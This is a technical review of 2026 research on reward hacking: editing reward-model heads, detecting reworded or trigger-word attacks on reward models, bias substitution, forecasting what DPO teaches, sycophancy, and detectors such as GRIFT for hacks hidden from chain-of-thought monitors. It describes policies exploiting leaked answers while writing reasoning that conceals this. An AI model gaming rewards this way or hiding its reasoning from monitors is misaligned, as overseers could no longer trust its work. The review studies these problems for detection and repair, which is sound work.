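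For each of the three or four fault types a reward model is most vulnerable to, HARVE averages the representation differences (hacked minus good) over the training pairs where the hacked response scored higher. It then projects the head w onto the span of the resulting directions and subtracts α times that projection from w.

The chosen values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, and any value above 1 reverses the head's preference for those directions instead of removing it. At 2.5, the head penalizes them 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward them. This helps on a benchmark where the hacked response is always worse, but it could penalize good responses that share the same features.

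In the results table, the eight reward models' average preference for good responses on the targeted faults rose from 62 to 86 percent (the paper's text gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points). On the other faults, five models improved and three got slightly worse, although the text says all eight improved. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose for seven models, but half of the total gain came from one, RM-Mistral. Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench when choosing α.

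Selecting only pairs that fool the model, where the head w gives the hacked response the higher score, guarantees that the hacking directions have a positive cosine with w, even if the differences between responses are random. The paper presents this selection as important because it raises the average cosine from −0.05 to 0.24, but the average had to rise. Each direction also comes from very few pairs, since the training set has about 20 for each type of fault.

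### Style and the remainder

To find out how much of each hacking direction is general style, Liu and colleagues compared the representations of the longest and shortest quarter of good responses. This gives a style direction, which probably also reflects polish and elaboration. They then split each hacking direction v into two parts:

v = (v · style) × style + remainder.

The table gives the average cosine between the hacking and style directions, and the change in percentage points on the targeted faults after removing each part.

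| Reward model | Cosine with style | Style only | Remainder only | Whole direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.51 | −4.0 | +6.0 | +27.9 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.65 | −15.4 | +3.9 | +19.6 |
| GRM Llama 3B | 0.46 | +8.6 | +2.8 | +27.3 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3B | 0.44 | +1.1 | +6.9 | +10.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 0.20 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +13.0 |
| FsfairX 8B | 0.27 | −2.1 | +7.7 | +13.8 |
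| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.52 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +12.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.17 | +0.4 | +8.3 | +8.7 |
| Mean | 0.40 | −0.8 | +5.3 | +16.7 |

Removing style helped one model considerably but seriously harmed another, so it isn't a safe general fix. In the largest model, the remainder accounts for nearly all of the hacking, and style has little to do with it.

Removing the whole direction has a much larger effect than the effects of removing its two parts added together. Liu and colleagues conclude that hacking arises from directions that interact, but a linear head has no interactions. For a response difference that lies along v, the score changes from removing style and from removing the remainder add up exactly to the change from removing v. The extra effect can come from measuring accuracy, which counts correct rankings, instead of scores. Suppose a hacked response leads by 1.0, with 0.4 due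 to style and 0.6 due to the remainder. Removing either part alone leaves it ahead, so accuracy doesn't change, while removing both erases the lead.

### Features that change when the meaning doesn't

A policy under training can also find wordings that the reward model happens to score well. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies this weakness with three kinds of change meant to preserve a response's meaning. In the first, GPT-4o repeatedly rewords the parts of each response that the score is most sensitive to, until the reward model reverses its preference. The second adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The third inserts a trigger word into the prompt given to a reward model that an attacker has trained to react to that word.

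For each pair of responses, the method computes the absolute difference in every sparse autoencoder feature. A feature counts as unstable if its average difference shifts a lot when the text changes. A small classifier uses these differences to detect altered pairs whose ranking has flipped. According to the paper, the features separate such pairs from ordinary ones far better than raw activations do.

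The classifier may partly be detecting the alteration itself. An added warning or trigger word changes the activations whether or not the ranking flips. Comparing flipped pairs with pairs that received the same alteration but kept their ranking would help distinguish detecting the flip from detecting the alteration. It is also debatable whether a response still means the same thing when a statement that it is harmful is added at the end.

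The paper proposes two repairs that don't change the reward model's weights. One finds the features whose activity rises most after the alterations and multiplies them by zero or a negative number, which removes or reverses them much as α does in HARVE. The other learns a correction to the score that can differ for each response. The paper reports far fewer wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination. However, both repairs learn from known alterations, and a policy can find others.

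### When one bias replaces another

These edits all aim to make a reward model safer to optimize against, but most of the tests above score a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests can't show whether an edit worked, because a policy trained on the edited reward may shift to another flaw. The edits it criticizes include the method from *One Bias After Another*, a paper with which it shares three authors.

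A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose a reward model gives length and confidence a weight of 1 each, β is 1, and the two features vary normally in the reference policy's responses, with variance 1 and covariance −0.5. The covariance is negative because hedging takes words. The best policy under this reward shifts the average features by

(covariance matrix × reward weights) / β,

so length and confidence both rise by 0.5. If we now delete length from the reward, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1. The policy has become twice as overconfident, even though the reward's weight on confidence is the same as before.

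If the covariance were +0.5, the same edit would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1. No test of the reward model on a fixed set of responses could distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in the policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct four reference policies for which the same edit gets identical test results but leads to four different outcomes, including success, substitution and overcorrection. Even a test that uses the true quality of every response can't distinguish the four cases.

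In this example, confidence would rise by the same 0.5 even if it had no weight in the reward, because the rise comes from the correlation in the policy's responses. The word "substitution" suggests that the policy moves on to the next flaw in the reward, but the rise can happen even when the reward model has no second bias.

### The evidence for substitution

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The table shows average results from four runs with no penalty and four with the strongest penalty.

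| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Whether this is substitution is less certain, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and a penalty on length may harm open answers directly. Under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, any harmful edit is substitution if another unwanted feature also shifts, whether or not that shift caused the harm. Repeating the experiment with the confidence direction deleted from the reward model would help separate these explanations.

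They also retested two published corrections for length by having each reward model pick the best of 64 responses. One correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. But a reward model chooses among responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four newer models favored shorter responses after the correction. For three of them, the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before. The other correction, the deletion method of Fein and colleagues, did better, but it still lowered response quality for one of five reward models. These results show that a correction can do well in its original evaluation and still fail in use. The retests didn't include measures of confidence or sycophancy, so they don't show substitution.

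Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. For twelve of them, the papers reported better policies but not what happened to other unwanted features. This missing evidence doesn't mean that the corrections failed.

### Do edits to several components escape?

Editing several components protects against substitution among them, but it can increase the effect on others. Suppose a third feature in the earlier example, flattery, has a covariance of −0.4 with both length and confidence. Deleting length from the reward raises flattery by 0.4, and deleting both raises it by 0.8. If the two covariances had opposite signs, the effects would cancel. More edits therefore don't reliably reduce drift, and the result again depends on the policy. Lamparth and colleagues similarly conclude that a multi-feature edit can at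 best rule out substitution among the measured features.

Measured correlations don't reliably predict the outcome either. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, even though this correlation suggests that a length penalty might encourage it.

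HARVE and patterning are the most developed methods for editing several components, but neither study trained a policy with the resulting reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any edit with at least two reference policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses. Decomposing the preference data could add features to that list that nobody thought to track, if the components also predict how a policy will change.

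## Do the components predict how a policy changes in training?

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested this on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its OLMo 3 models. They forecast from the pairs alone which features DPO would strengthen or weaken, then ran DPO and compared the forecast with the result.

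### How the forecast works

They forecast how training changes a Llama 3.1 8B model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the model's activations and ran it over both responses in every pair. Because an autoencoder this large splits one behavior across many features, they combined features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 groups.

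For pair i and feature group m, they compute

u(i,m) = (features active only on the chosen response − features active only on the rejected response) / features in the group.

A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1 percent of a response's tokens. Features active on both responses cancel, much as shared features do in a pair gradient.

An average of u over the whole dataset could hide opposite lessons in different kinds of conversation, so Bhalla and colleagues also sort the pairs into 512 clusters. They cluster by the total activity of each feature group in the two responses together, which is the same whichever response won. A pair whose chosen response refuses can therefore share a cluster with a pair whose rejected response refuses. The forecast for cluster k and group m is

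effect(k,m) = average u(i,m) inside cluster k − average u(i,m) outside it.

Subtracting the outside average removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.

A second version starts by grouping features that are active on the same prompts. It then selects the pairs whose prompts activate a group most strongly and compares the response differences in those pairs with those in the rest of the data. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice. In both versions, GPT-5-mini describes the clusters and the researchers read examples.

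To filter out flukes in the first version, Bhalla and colleagues compute each effect separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered pairs, and keep it only if the two signs agree. About half of the effects would pass this check even if none were real, and there are over 400,000 combinations of group and cluster before they discard the smallest ones. They then rank the remaining effects by the smaller of the two values, which gives better protection. But both halves use the same autoencoder and clusters, so the check doesn't test whether a new autoencoder would find the same groups.

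### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To score the forecast, Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO, measured the feature groups in both, and compared the changes with the predictions. R² was 0.9 for the version that starts from responses and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. R² usually means the share of the variation in the observed changes that a straight-line fit on the predictions accounts for.

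A few large changes can produce a high R² on their own. Suppose there are 100 feature groups, and ten of them change by 13 units, half up and half down, exactly as predicted. For the other 90, the predicted and actual changes are typically about 1 unit in size and unrelated to each other. R² would still be about 0.90, although the predictions are useless for those 90 groups. This may partly apply to Dolci, because formatting, stock refusal phrases and a generic assistant tone are prominent throughout it.

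Length could also raise the figure. Longer responses tend to activate more features, so if the chosen responses are longer and DPO makes the model wordier, many groups will rise in both measurements, whatever they represent. The prompts also come from Dolci, so the score doesn't measure how well the forecast holds for other users' requests.

Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the research, gives the 0.9 but not the 0.58, though three of its four case studies come from the version that scored 0.58. It also argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what training will do, while Goodfire's method measures it. The validation doesn't compare the method with forecasts made by a language model or from simple counts of words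 and formatting, so we can't tell how much the autoencoder adds.

All these results are the company's own. The OLMo 2 retraining study supports the general idea that preference pairs can be traced to behaviors, but Santiago Aranguri is an author of both that study and this one. Dolci is public, so other groups could repeat the test.

### Weakened refusals

The forecast about refusals is more convincing than the R², because the researchers checked it with safety benchmarks that don't involve the autoencoder. In many Dolci pairs, the preferred response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, often when the user presents the request as fiction. The researchers forecast that DPO would weaken refusals, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 15.7 to 21.7 percent. The rate also rose in two OLMo models trained on Dolci and in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on another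 public dataset, Tülu 3.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, and scored each response by its projection on this direction. One intervention removed the 5 percent of pairs that most strongly favored compliance over refusal. Another, reward shaping, changed the DPO loss to

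loss = −log s(D + λ × (refusal score of chosen − refusal score of rejected)),

where D is the usual difference in implicit reward and λ is negative.

The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, and the percentage of safe requests that the model answered.

| Model | Harmful, before DPO | DPO | Filtered | Shaped | Safe requests answered, before DPO | DPO | Filtered | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
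| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 |

Bhalla and colleagues favor reward shaping, which gives the fewest harmful responses. But it made three of the four models refuse more safe requests than they did before DPO. Filtering looks like the better compromise because, compared with the model before DPO, it lowered the rate of harmful responses in every case (only barely for Llama) and raised the share of safe requests answered. Both methods kept accuracy on general benchmarks within about 1 point of standard DPO.

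Reward shaping changes the error weight, which in DPO normally starts at 0.5 for every pair. With λ = −2, a pair whose chosen response scores one unit lower on refusal gets a weight of 0.12, and a pair whose chosen response scores one unit higher gets 0.88. Each pair's gradient still points in the same direction, so the method can't remove a refusal component from a pair while keeping the rest of what the model learns from it. Pairs that favor refusal count for more, which may be why the models also became more cautious with safe requests.

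The researchers used the feature groups to find the problem, but they used a separately computed direction to select the pairs for the repair. The repair therefore shows that those pairs matter, but not that the feature groups divide the data correctly.

### Invented links and other rare behaviors

The version that starts from prompts found narrower problems. In one cluster, users asked for resources on sensitive topics and the chosen responses offered links. After DPO, the model gave many more links on such topics, and most of them did not work. Other clusters rewarded praising users for confused questions about physics, rewarded a peculiar genre of crude fan fiction, or helped the model recognize which benchmark a question came from.

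Bhalla and colleagues tested each behavior on 100 prompts. The table shows the total number of invented links, GPT-5.5's ratings of praise and fan fiction on a scale from 1 to 7, and the share of benchmarks named correctly.

| Behavior | Before DPO | DPO | Suspect pairs removed | Best reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise in physics answers | 1.32 | 2.18 | not reported | 1.80 |
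| Benchmark recognition | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Fan fiction | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | not reported |

All four behaviors increased, as forecast, but Bhalla and colleagues chose them as some of the most striking examples, so the result doesn't show how often such forecasts are right. The attempts to prevent the increases mostly failed. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen response reduced the rise in invented links by only about 15 percent, and this was the only statistically significant improvement. Removing the clusters for benchmark recognition and fan fiction didn't help at all.

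A cluster can therefore predict a change without being its main cause. If the suspect pairs were responsible, training without them should have prevented most of the change. For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data, and suggest that DPO amplified something the model had already learned. The remaining pairs may have been enough to amplify it. For the links, pairs that favor detailed, official-sounding answers might teach the model to add links even if no chosen response contains one. Goodfire promises to trace behaviors back to the responsible data, but the retraining results don't support that for these three behaviors.

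The interventions also changed features they weren't aimed at. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, they usually reduced emojis, tables and dashes too. Interventions based on single autoencoder features were more precise but had less effect on their target. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder splits bold text into several features by context, so that acting on one leaves the others in place.

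Behaviors planted in the training data were easier to suppress. The researchers rewrote about 5 percent of the SFT and preference data so that responses mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned them in about half its answers on one set of benchmarks. Reward shaping and three other interventions greatly reduced this. In the paper, the goblin direction comes from separate examples written for the purpose, so the experiment tests whether the method can fix a known problem but not whether it can find one, though the announcement presents it as proof of both.

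### Which differences improve a reasoning model?

A forecast like Goodfire's is based on the differences already in a dataset. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the differences to see which ones improve a policy. The study used DPO to train Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of solutions to math problems. It measured accuracy on math, science and coding benchmarks, but not unwanted behaviors.

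Lee and colleagues first varied the gap between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected solutions. The rejected solutions always came from a model with 3 billion parameters, and the chosen ones from models with 4 to 49 billion. A larger gap hardly affected math scores but steadily improved science and coding scores. Another language model rated the solutions on five qualities: use of the facts given, a sensible plan, logical flow between steps, correct calculation and lack of padding. The average gap in logical flow grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale as the model writing the chosen solutions improved. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to these wider gaps in quality, but all five widened together, along with any other differences between a stronger model's writing and a weaker one's.

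One of their comparisons shows that the difference between two responses matters more than how good either one is. Nemotron-8B got worse when they trained it to imitate solutions by a weak 7-billion-parameter model. When they used the same solutions as the chosen responses in DPO, with the 3-billion-parameter model's solutions as the rejected ones, it improved about as much as with pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. We would expect this from the subtraction in the pair gradient.

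One experiment tested whether correct answers drive the learning, with four datasets built from the same 3,500 problems. In the first, the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect, and the second reversed this. In the third, both solutions were correct, and in the fourth, both were incorrect. Training on each dataset, even the reversed one, raised math accuracy from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent. The first dataset raised it most.

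Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, but this reading has a problem. For small steps, reversing the pairs reverses the update, so if a difference between correct and incorrect solutions improves the model in one order, the reverse order should harm the model. And since one model wrote all the solutions, two correct ones have no consistent difference in quality unless something else determined which was chosen. A gain that appears in all four datasets may come from an effect of DPO that doesn't depend on the order, or from noise in the benchmarks. Training on the same pairs, with the chosen solution in each picked at random, would show how large that effect is. Any forecast based on chosen-minus-rejected differences would miss such a gain.

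Finally, they selected the pairs with the largest gap in each quality. Logical flow was the most reliable criterion. On hard math problems, training on 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 points of training on the full set of 16,500. But their main comparison doesn't include 5,000 random pairs, so the full set may have been larger than necessary.

### Was the behavior there before?

A decomposition of preference data can explain only what changes during preference training. This limit matters for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which researchers often blame on human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Their three benchmarks test whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with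 the user's stated opinion, or spares the user's feelings when giving personal advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
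| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Spares the user's feelings | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues emphasize that the SFT models already had at least 92 percent of the score they had after preference training. That figure can understate the effect of preference training. Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 12.7 points during SFT and 7.2 during preference training, so preference training accounted for over a third of the increase, even though the SFT model had 92 percent of the later score. For OLMo 3, preference training raised all three scores. Still, the main conclusion holds, since most of the sycophancy was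 present before preference training.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They computed a sycophancy direction from each final model's activations, checked that it could steer the model, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In two of the three model families, preference data and SFT data activated it about equally on average. But there is far more SFT data, and for every model, the four datasets that activated the direction most were SFT datasets. They say this evidence is suggestive but doesn't prove a cause.

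Average activation is also a poor guide to what preference data teaches, because flattery that both responses share cancels in the pair gradient. If only the chosen responses flatter, the average may be lower than if both did, but the gradient toward flattery is strong. The average is more informative for SFT, which has no rejected responses and so no cancellation.

These results suggest measuring sycophancy before preference training if the preference data has a flattery component. If the model is already sycophantic, the component may be real but explain little of the final behavior, and removing its pairs won't undo what the model learned in SFT. The evidence that preference training caused a behavior is stronger when the earlier model lacked it, as with harmful compliance in the OLMo 2 study.

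A flat average can also hide a change in a narrow setting. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci barely affected a broad set of sycophancy benchmarks, in line with Yang and colleagues, but increased praise in answers to confused physics questions. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the preference data increased sycophancy in general or that it had no effect on it.

### Fixed pairs and new responses

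Every forecast in this section concerns DPO or a closely related method, where the training responses exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and only those responses produce updates. A feature common in the preference pairs may be rare in the policy's responses, or vice versa.

For example, suppose a policy includes a link in its answer with probability p, and a link earns one extra point of reward. Ignoring the penalty for straying from the reference model, reinforcement learning pushes the log-odds of a link by p × (1 − p) on average. If the policy adds links to 10 percent of its answers, the push is 0.09. At 0.1 percent, it is about 0.001, ninety times smaller. A DPO pair with a link only in the chosen response pushes the log-odds by β times the error weight, and at the start of training that push does not depend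 on how often the policy writes links.

A forecast from preference pairs could correctly predict what a reward model prefers but still be wrong, at least for a long time, about what the policy learns from it. Once links become common enough in the policy's responses, training reinforces them more strongly and the behavior can spread quickly. The policy may also start producing responses unlike any in the pairs, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

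Some reinforcement learning doesn't use preference pairs. After DPO, OLMo 3's training used rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent in that stage, more than in SFT and DPO combined. An analysis of the preference pairs would have missed this increase. Tülu 3's agreement rose by only 1.5 points in the same kind of stage, so this kind of training doesn't always produce such a large increase, and the measurements don't show what caused the increase in OLMo 3.

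Goodfire's announcement opens by saying the method predicts what reinforcement learning will amplify, although the experiments used only DPO. It lists verifiable rewards and training on newly generated responses as future work. One way to extend the forecast would be to sample responses from the policy at regular intervals, compare the features of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompt, and predict only the next stretch of training.

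## How can reward hacking in a policy be traced to parts of its training signal?

During reinforcement learning, a hack spreads when the policy happens to write a hacked response, the response receives a high reward, and an update makes similar responses more likely. To find the cause, some researchers decompose the gradients of individual responses, while others decompose the total change in the policy's parameters, the reward itself, or the change in how often a trait appears.

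### Rewards without preference pairs

If the reward comes from a reward model, a hack may originate in the preference pairs that trained it. There are no such pairs when a program checks the answer, as in the last stage of OLMo 3's training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes other possible sources: the checker may accept incomplete solutions, the prompt may leak the answer, or the question may have so few possible answers that guessing often works.

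Preference pairs can contribute to a hack against an automatic checker if training on them with DPO in an earlier round made the behavior more common, because reinforcement learning is slow to strengthen behaviors the policy rarely shows. Removing the responsible pairs might delay the hack, but the checker would still reward it.

Much of the evidence on tracing hacks concerns automatic checks, so it can't simply be carried over to reward models.

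### Grouping responses by their gradients

Wang and colleagues propose GRIFT (Gradient Fingerprint) for hacks that are not visible in the policy's written reasoning. In one example, a math problem includes its own answer, 6, disguised as a problem ID. The policy writes a plausible derivation of 6 that never mentions the ID, but it answers 5 when the ID is removed.

GRIFT starts with the gradient of the ordinary language modeling loss on a response, given its prompt. It adds small LoRA matrices to the five layers whose representations differ most from those of the layer before, and takes the gradient for those matrices alone. It then compresses this gradient with a random projection and scales the result to length 1. Using five layers was 3.6 times faster than using all the parameters, and detection was better. LoRA usually starts with one matrix in each pair set to zero, so the gradient is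 already a random compression of the layer's full gradient before the projection.

K-means then sorts the compressed gradients into two clusters. For each cluster, an expert reads the 16 responses nearest the center and decides whether they look like hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model played the expert and wasn't told what the loophole was. Every response finally gets the score

s(squared distance to the honest center − squared distance to the hacking center),

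where s is the logistic function from the first section. If the two squared distances are 1.1 and 0.7, the score is s(0.4), or about 0.60. A high score therefore means a likely hack, although the paper's introduction describes the score the other way round.

When we expand the two squared distances, the terms that contain only the fingerprint cancel, leaving a constant plus twice the inner product of the fingerprint with the difference between the centers. GRIFT therefore measures how much of a single component each response contains, and k-means finds that component without labels.

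### How well GRIFT detects hacks

Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on policies saved at intervals during the part of training when hacks were present but not yet dominant. In two of the tasks, math and coding, the prompts contained leaked answers. The third task, AR-LSAT, consists of multiple-choice logic questions, which the policy can answer correctly by guessing.

GRIFT was compared with two other detectors using F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. CoT-Monitor asks a language model to read the policy's reasoning and judge whether the response is a hack. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at different points and makes the policy answer immediately, since a policy that already has the answer needs little of its reasoning to produce it.

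On AR-LSAT, GRIFT had an F1 of about 80 percent, compared with about 60 for TRACE and 40 for CoT-Monitor. On code, the scores were about 80, 60 and 10 percent, in the same order. On the math problems, GRIFT found hacks from the first checkpoints on, while the other two detectors reached at most 53 and 43 percent in the early steps. The paper's main claim is a relative improvement of over 25 percent, and going from 60 to 80 would be an improvement of 33 percent.

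F1 depends heavily on how common hacks are. With hacks as the positive class, a detector that flags every response scores 67 percent if half the responses are hacks, 80 percent if two thirds are, and 95 percent if nine tenths are. GRIFT's score fell once hacks exceeded 90 percent of responses, because k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size. The same tendency should cause errors when hacks are very rare, since the two clusters would then probably divide the honest responses by some other property.

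Another problem is that GRIFT might be separating easy problems from hard ones, because of how the responses were labeled. For math and code, a response counted as honest if it stayed correct when a wrong hint replaced the right one, and as a hack if it became wrong. The policy's responses will therefore mostly be labeled honest on problems it can solve by itself and hacks on problems it can't. A researcher could check for this by removing the hint from the prompts for the same hard problems and seeing whether GRIFT still flags the policy's responses, which would mean it is detecting difficulty.

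For AR-LSAT, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the correct solution. This rule would count a policy as hacking even if it tried to solve the problem, reasoned badly and reached the right answer by chance. GPT-5 is also much stronger than Qwen2.5-72B, CoT-Monitor's judge, and this difference may explain some of the 40-point gap. GRIFT also used 32 inspected examples, which the other two detectors lacked.

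Wang and colleagues also used the scores in rejection fine-tuning, where a policy is trained on those of its own responses that pass a filter. Adding GRIFT to the filter reduced hacking, improved performance on the real task, and narrowed the gap to a policy trained with the loopholes closed. This is better evidence than F1 that the component is useful, though a filter that removed responses to hard problems might have some of the same effect.

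GRIFT can trace a hack to a group of responses, and then to the prompts that produced them. If many of those prompts contain a problem ID, a person may spot the leak. GRIFT doesn't trace the hack to preference pairs, because these rewards didn't come from any.

### Splitting the total change in the weights

A researcher can also wait until training ends and decompose its overall effect. For each weight matrix, subtract the starting values from the final ones. Singular value decomposition writes the difference as

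change in the matrix = σ(1) × u(1) v(1)ᵀ + σ(2) × u(2) v(2)ᵀ + …,

where v(k) is a direction in the layer's input, u(k) is the direction it now adds to the output, and σ(k) is the strength of the effect. Repeating this for checkpoints along the way shows when each direction appears.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the space spanned by the strongest directions evolves linearly throughout reinforcement learning, across 13 language models and 10 algorithms. Extrapolating from a short early stretch made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance. This finding is about training in general, so to study reward hacking it would be useful to compare two runs that differ only in whether the policy can exploit the loophole. Comparing two runs without the loophole would then show how much the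 directions vary by chance.

Even if the runs differ, a singular direction need not be a hack and nothing else. Suppose that honest training adds 3 × a vᵀ to a matrix and the hack adds 4 × b vᵀ, where a and b are at right angles and both have length 1. Because the two changes respond to the same input direction v, their sum is

5 × (0.6 a + 0.8 b) vᵀ.

The decomposition returns this single direction, and anyone who blocks it to stop the hack also blocks what the policy learned honestly.

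*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) separates reward hacking from the policy's other learned behavior during training instead of afterwards. Its method, GRAFT, uses a monitor to flag hacked responses as the policy writes them. Flagged responses update only a small set of added parameters, which the developers delete at the end of training. Lowering the reward of flagged responses instead can teach the policy to hack in ways the monitor misses.

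In Hu and colleagues' experiments, deleting the added parameters could also prevent hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. This may be because once the added parameters make the policy hack, the rest of the network gains little from learning to hack too. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

GRAFT splits the training signal by response, using a label that someone has to supply. It would work with either kind of reward, but when the scores come from a reward model, it doesn't show which preference pairs led that model to reward the hack.

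### Reconstructing the reward from behavior

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies policies trained on rewards learned from preferences. It assumes that an auditor can sample responses from the policy before and after that training, but has neither the reward model nor the training records.

IR3 starts from the formula behind DPO, which expresses the reward through how much more probable the new policy makes a response than the old one did. To estimate this, IR3 trains a new network to pick out the one response from the new policy in a set that also contains K responses from the old one. If K is 1, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section, with the new policy's response marked as chosen. The network is in effect a reward model trained on artificial preference pairs, and it learns to prefer whatever the new policy does more often than the old one.

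This recovers the original reward, up to scale, only if training reached the best policy. In practice, training stops earlier, and updates on one kind of response also affect others. A behavior that the policy acquired as a side effect will receive positive reward in the reconstruction, even if it did not affect the reward model's score. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can lead to the same policy, and require only that the reconstruction explain how behavior changed.

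The new network ends in a linear head w. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the representation below the head as a sum of a few features, each with an activation f and a direction d. The score is then also a sum:

score = (w · d(1)) × f(1) + (w · d(2)) × f(2) + … + constant.

The autoencoder's training penalizes errors in both the representation and this score. Otherwise the autoencoder might drop a feature that is small in the representation but matters for the score.

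### An example with three features

Suppose the reconstructed reward has three features and a constant of zero. The table gives each feature's weight w · d, its average contribution to the score on known hacks, its contribution on one honest response, and the mean and standard deviation of its contribution over ordinary responses.

| Feature | Weight | Hacked responses | Honest response | Ordinary mean | Standard deviation |
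|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Repeating the question | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hedging | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.9 | 1.5 | | |

The hacked responses score 0.4 higher. To find the features responsible, IR3 subtracts each feature's mean contribution on ordinary responses from its contribution on hacked responses, then divides by the standard deviation. This gives −0.75 for correct steps, 4.7 for repetition and −1 for hedging. IR3 flags a feature if its contribution on hacked responses is positive and the result is above 2, so it flags only repetition.

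Beigi and colleagues propose four repairs. The first trains the policy further on the score without the flagged features, which is 0.3 for the hacked responses and 1.3 for the honest one. The second also subtracts the flagged part times a multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.5, the scores become −0.5 and 1.2. The third caps the average flagged contribution, typically at 10 to 20 percent of its original value, and adjusts the penalty until the policy stays under the cap. The fourth samples several responses to each prompt and, instead of using reinforcement learning, trains the policy to imitate those that score well through unflagged features.

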